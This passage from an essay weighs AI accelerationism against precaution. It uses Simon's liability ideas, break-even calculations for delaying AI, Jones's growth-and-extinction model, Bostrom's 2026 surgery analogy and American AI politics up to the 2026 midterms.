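Andreessen's historical example is nuclear power. He says people invented the precautionary principle to stop the large-scale use of civilian reactors, which he considers perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. This account is doubtful. Historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy in the early 1970s, when air pollution was a major concern. American utilities cancelled many reactors because construction costs rose sharply and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they expected,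 though stricter safety rules caused some of the extra cost.

His argument is stronger than his account of the history. Electricity that doesn't come from reactors has to come from other sources, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents. A rule that considers only the dangers of a new technology will therefore sometimes protect a more dangerous old one. The strictest form of the precautionary principle defeats itself, because nobody can prove that a pause is safe either. The sensible response is to compare the dangers of going ahead with the dangers of waiting. Engineers could do this for reactors using records from plants already running, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems much more capable than people.

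### From general rules to deliberate speed

Simon wanted governments to leave parents alone. He did not ask governments to promote births or any particular technology. MasterResource quotes his view that government should set market rules "as impersonal and as general as possible", with each person paying for the harm he or she does to others.

Andreessen, by contrast, wants the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology. He praises Richard Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, which was a government target for one favoured technology. Simon's rules do not set a pace for technology. If a company held back a model because it expected to pay for any damage it caused, as it might under those rules, the market would have slowed AI down and Simon would have no reason to object.

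Applying Simon's rule to AI suggests making developers liable for the harm they cause and requiring them to carry insurance. Liability would have made OpenAI pay for the Hugging Face break-in. Insurance would help with larger accidents, because victims could collect even if the developer went bankrupt, and insurers would have a reason to inspect a laboratory before covering it. Neither can compensate anyone for extinction, so a developer could pay for that risk only in advance.

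American economists often value a life at around $10 million, which makes the lives of everyone on Earth worth about $82,000 trillion. The bill for a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing them all would then be $820 billion, roughly eight times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning a year by July 2026. Many economists use a lower value for people in poorer countries, which would reduce the bill but still leave a very large one. Somebody would also have to estimate the risk without any past human extinctions to learn from, and Simon would not have trusted a government office to do it.

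Accelerationists can reasonably reply that, if Nordhaus is right that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, charging them for all of the harm would stop some projects that are good for the world. A model worth $1 billion to society might earn its developer $20 million. If it also did $100 million of damage on average, a developer who had to pay for all of it would cancel the model, although society would have gained a net $900 million. This is a good argument for subsidising useful research as well as charging for damage, but not for ignoring the damage. It is also much weaker for a project that might kill everyone, because the possible harm is so much larger than the gain.

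### What a year of delay has to achieve

Suppose AI would save 10 million lives a year, and a one-year delay would lose all 10 million, about 0.12 percent of the world's population. If only people now alive count, and every life counts equally, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points to save as many lives, in expectation, as it loses. A six-month pause would have to cut the risk by half as much.

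The assumption of 10 million could be too low by a factor of about six at most. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. If AI could prevent every one of those deaths from its first day, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to break even. Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the break-even point, because the people whom medicine saves are often old. If they gained 15 years each, while the average person has about 40 years left, the break-even point for 10 million lives would fall to about 0.05 percentage points.

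Whether a delay could achieve this depends partly on how large the risk is. For someone who puts it at 10 percent, a year's delay has to remove only about an eightieth of the risk to be worthwhile. At 2 percent, it has to remove about a sixteenth. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should reject the delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe, because the whole risk is smaller than the 0.12 percentage points the delay has to remove.

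OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026 is a useful test of Andreessen's position. If the pause delayed AI medicine by the full 11 days, it led to about 300,000 deaths on these figures. It was still worth it if the stricter rules that resulted reduced the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 27,000. Whether they did is debatable, but it isn't obvious that OpenAI should have kept going.

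The calculation also assumes that waiting makes AI safer. Waiting could make it more dangerous if careful developers stopped and careless ones caught up, or if companies kept stockpiling chips and then made a sudden leap when the pause ended. Such a delay would increase the risk from AI while also postponing its life-saving benefits. For most people who think the risk is at least a few percent, whether delay reduces it matters more than how many lives AI would save.

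### Jones's model of growth and extinction

AI might also make people much richer, which the calculation above leaves out. Charles Jones, the economist whose equation for new ideas appeared earlier, included it in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper whose journal version is Jones (2024). He imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year raises consumption by 10 percent, and each year brings some chance, δ, that everyone dies. The society should continue as long as:

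δ × *v* ≤ growth rate

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, and each consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. If the annual risk is 2 percent, multiplying it by 6 gives 12 percent, which exceeds the 10 percent growth, so the society should never start. If the risk is 1 percent, it should start, but *v* rises as people get richer and have more to lose, and the society should stop once *v* reaches 10.

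How long that takes depends on how quickly people get less out of extra consumption. Economists describe this with a number called gamma (γ). When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. With an annual risk of 1 percent, Jones gets these results:

| γ | How long to run the AI | Gain in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
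|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times as much | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% more | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% more | 2% |

With γ at 1, it is optimal in the model to accept a one-in-three chance of killing everybody in exchange for vast wealth. With γ at 2, it is optimal to stop after less than five years, because satisfaction then has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, death is 0, an average American's life today is 6, and a life of infinite wealth is 7. If γ is 2 or more, satisfying all human wants would improve life by a sixth at most, even if those wants are infinite, as Andreessen writes.

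Poorer people have more to gain. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a *v* of 2.5, and would accept the AI with a 2 percent annual risk that the American would refuse. The AI could kill them both, so going ahead with it would expose the American to a risk that only the poorer person would accept.

In a second version of the model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This table gives the highest risk that society should accept:

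| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives justify far more, because the ceiling on satisfaction from wealth doesn't apply to added years of life. So if people value wealth in the way most economists assume, accelerationists should rest their case on medicine and say less about the abundance of goods, such as copper and wheat, that Simon emphasized.

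When Jones gives future generations much more weight, keeps γ at 2 and assumes infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen life. If it does, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. The 91 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that people would never find another way to live longer without AI.

Jones calls the annual risks in his model "completely made up" and offers the model to show what matters, not as a verdict on AI. The model's main limitation is that society must choose between AI now and no AI ever. With γ at 2, 10 percent growth and a halved death rate, society should accept a 29 percent risk if the alternative is never having AI. But if the same society could wait a year, waiting would be better as long as it reduced a 10 percent risk to about 9.5 percent. Jones agrees that it may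 be best to wait while the risk is falling. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model, and a 2025 correction to his code showed that a pause was optimal in some cases. Jones has since written a paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk, which he lists in Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

### Bostrom's patient

Nick Bostrom spent years warning about existential risk, so his 2026 paper surprised many of his readers. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. The operation might kill the patient, but so will the disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligent AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when:

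(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

The arithmetic is correct, but few people would take the gamble. The calculation rates a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years of life as slightly better than a certain 40. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, a rate Bostrom also tries, and death rates are constant before and after, the threshold falls to about 44 percent. If AI adds only 20 years to life, the threshold is 33 percent even without that discount.

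The 97 percent also comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting, he usually finds a delay worthwhile if the risk is high and safety research is making progress, though seldom a delay of ten years or more. He suggests moving quickly until developers have the capability, then pausing briefly before they fully deploy it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Andreessen objects to any slowing, so he could not accept even this brief pause. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, by contrast, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

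Bostrom explicitly counts only people who already exist. Counting everyone who might ever live gives nearly the opposite answer. Bostrom (2003) calculated that, for a utilitarian who does this, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Both results follow from their assumptions, so anyone who quotes the 97 percent without saying whose lives were counted leaves out the most important assumption.

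### When discovery makes people safer

Stagnation could also be deadly for humanity as a whole. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Even so, *How vulnerable is the world?*, which he wrote with van der Merwe, argues that ending all technological development would be harmful enough to count as a catastrophe itself.

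In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, David Deutsch replied that each white ball removes some of the black ones. He points out that plagues once killed a third of the people in the places they struck, and that a ten-kilometre asteroid would have ended humanity at almost any time in its history. He says such an asteroid would now just mean higher taxes to pay for deflecting it, which overstates what today's rockets can do. He adds that his reply is not a law of nature and that the next ball could be black. His interviewer passed on an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, that destroying things is much easier than building them.

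How well the reply works depends on the kind of black ball. Bostrom and van der Merwe describe three:

- **Worse global warming.** Millions of people each do a little damage that adds up to disaster. Deutsch's reply works well here, because cheap clean energy would remove the reason to do the damage. It is also the case most like Simon's copper shortage.
- **A safe first strike.** A new weapon lets one country destroy another before it can retaliate. An invention can help here too. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack, so striking first made less sense. But this came about 20 years after the bomb, and the world had to get through those years without it.
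- **Easy nukes.** Anyone can build a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. No defensive invention is in sight, and a single person could destroy a city.

The last case leads Bostrom and van der Merwe to imagine a state that makes everyone wear a camera and microphone around the neck. They don't endorse it, and they list ways a despot could abuse it. Still, it shows that fear of a black ball could justify coercion on a scale Indira Gandhi never attempted, and accelerationists are right to worry about that.

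Faster research reduces some of these dangers. Suppose a weapon brings a 1 percent chance of disaster each year until somebody invents a defence, which takes ten years. The total risk is about 9.6 percent. If all research went twice as fast, the defence would arrive in five years and the risk would fall to 4.9 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2020, which Bostrom summarises, that faster growth can get humanity through a dangerous period sooner and so improve its long-run chances, even if it raises the risk in the short run.

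But faster research doesn't reduce a danger that comes from the invention itself. If the first superintelligent AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone when somebody switches it on, doubling the pace of all research brings the same risk sooner. The risk falls only if people learn to control such an AI before they build it. Faster research also leaves governments less time to respond, unless they speed up too.

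Zimet calls stagnation an "even surer death knell" than rising intelligence. Over millions of years he is probably right, since the sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. That is a strong objection to giving up technology for good, but it barely applies to a pause of a few years or to letting research into controlling AI get ahead of research into making it more powerful.

### The argument in American politics

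By 2026 some members of Congress supported restraints on AI. Zimet notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres until the country had strong safeguards, and that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had called for a ban on self-driving cars to protect drivers' jobs.

President Donald Trump's administration had at first opposed restraints on AI. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. The next month his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The White House's action plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, called for removing regulations that held AI back. As its title suggests, the plan stressed the danger of losing to foreign rivals more than the harm to patients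 that Andreessen and Pessimists Archive had in mind.

Both sides of the AI debate set up campaign groups for the November 2026 midterm elections. Andreessen's firm helped fund Leading the Future, which opposed strict regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but this is poor evidence of what voters thought about AI, since they had many other issues to consider. A bill to slow AI down would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Sanders and Hawley both talk about lost jobs, which voters can notice for themselves, whereas deaths from delaying AI and the risk of extinction are still forecasts.
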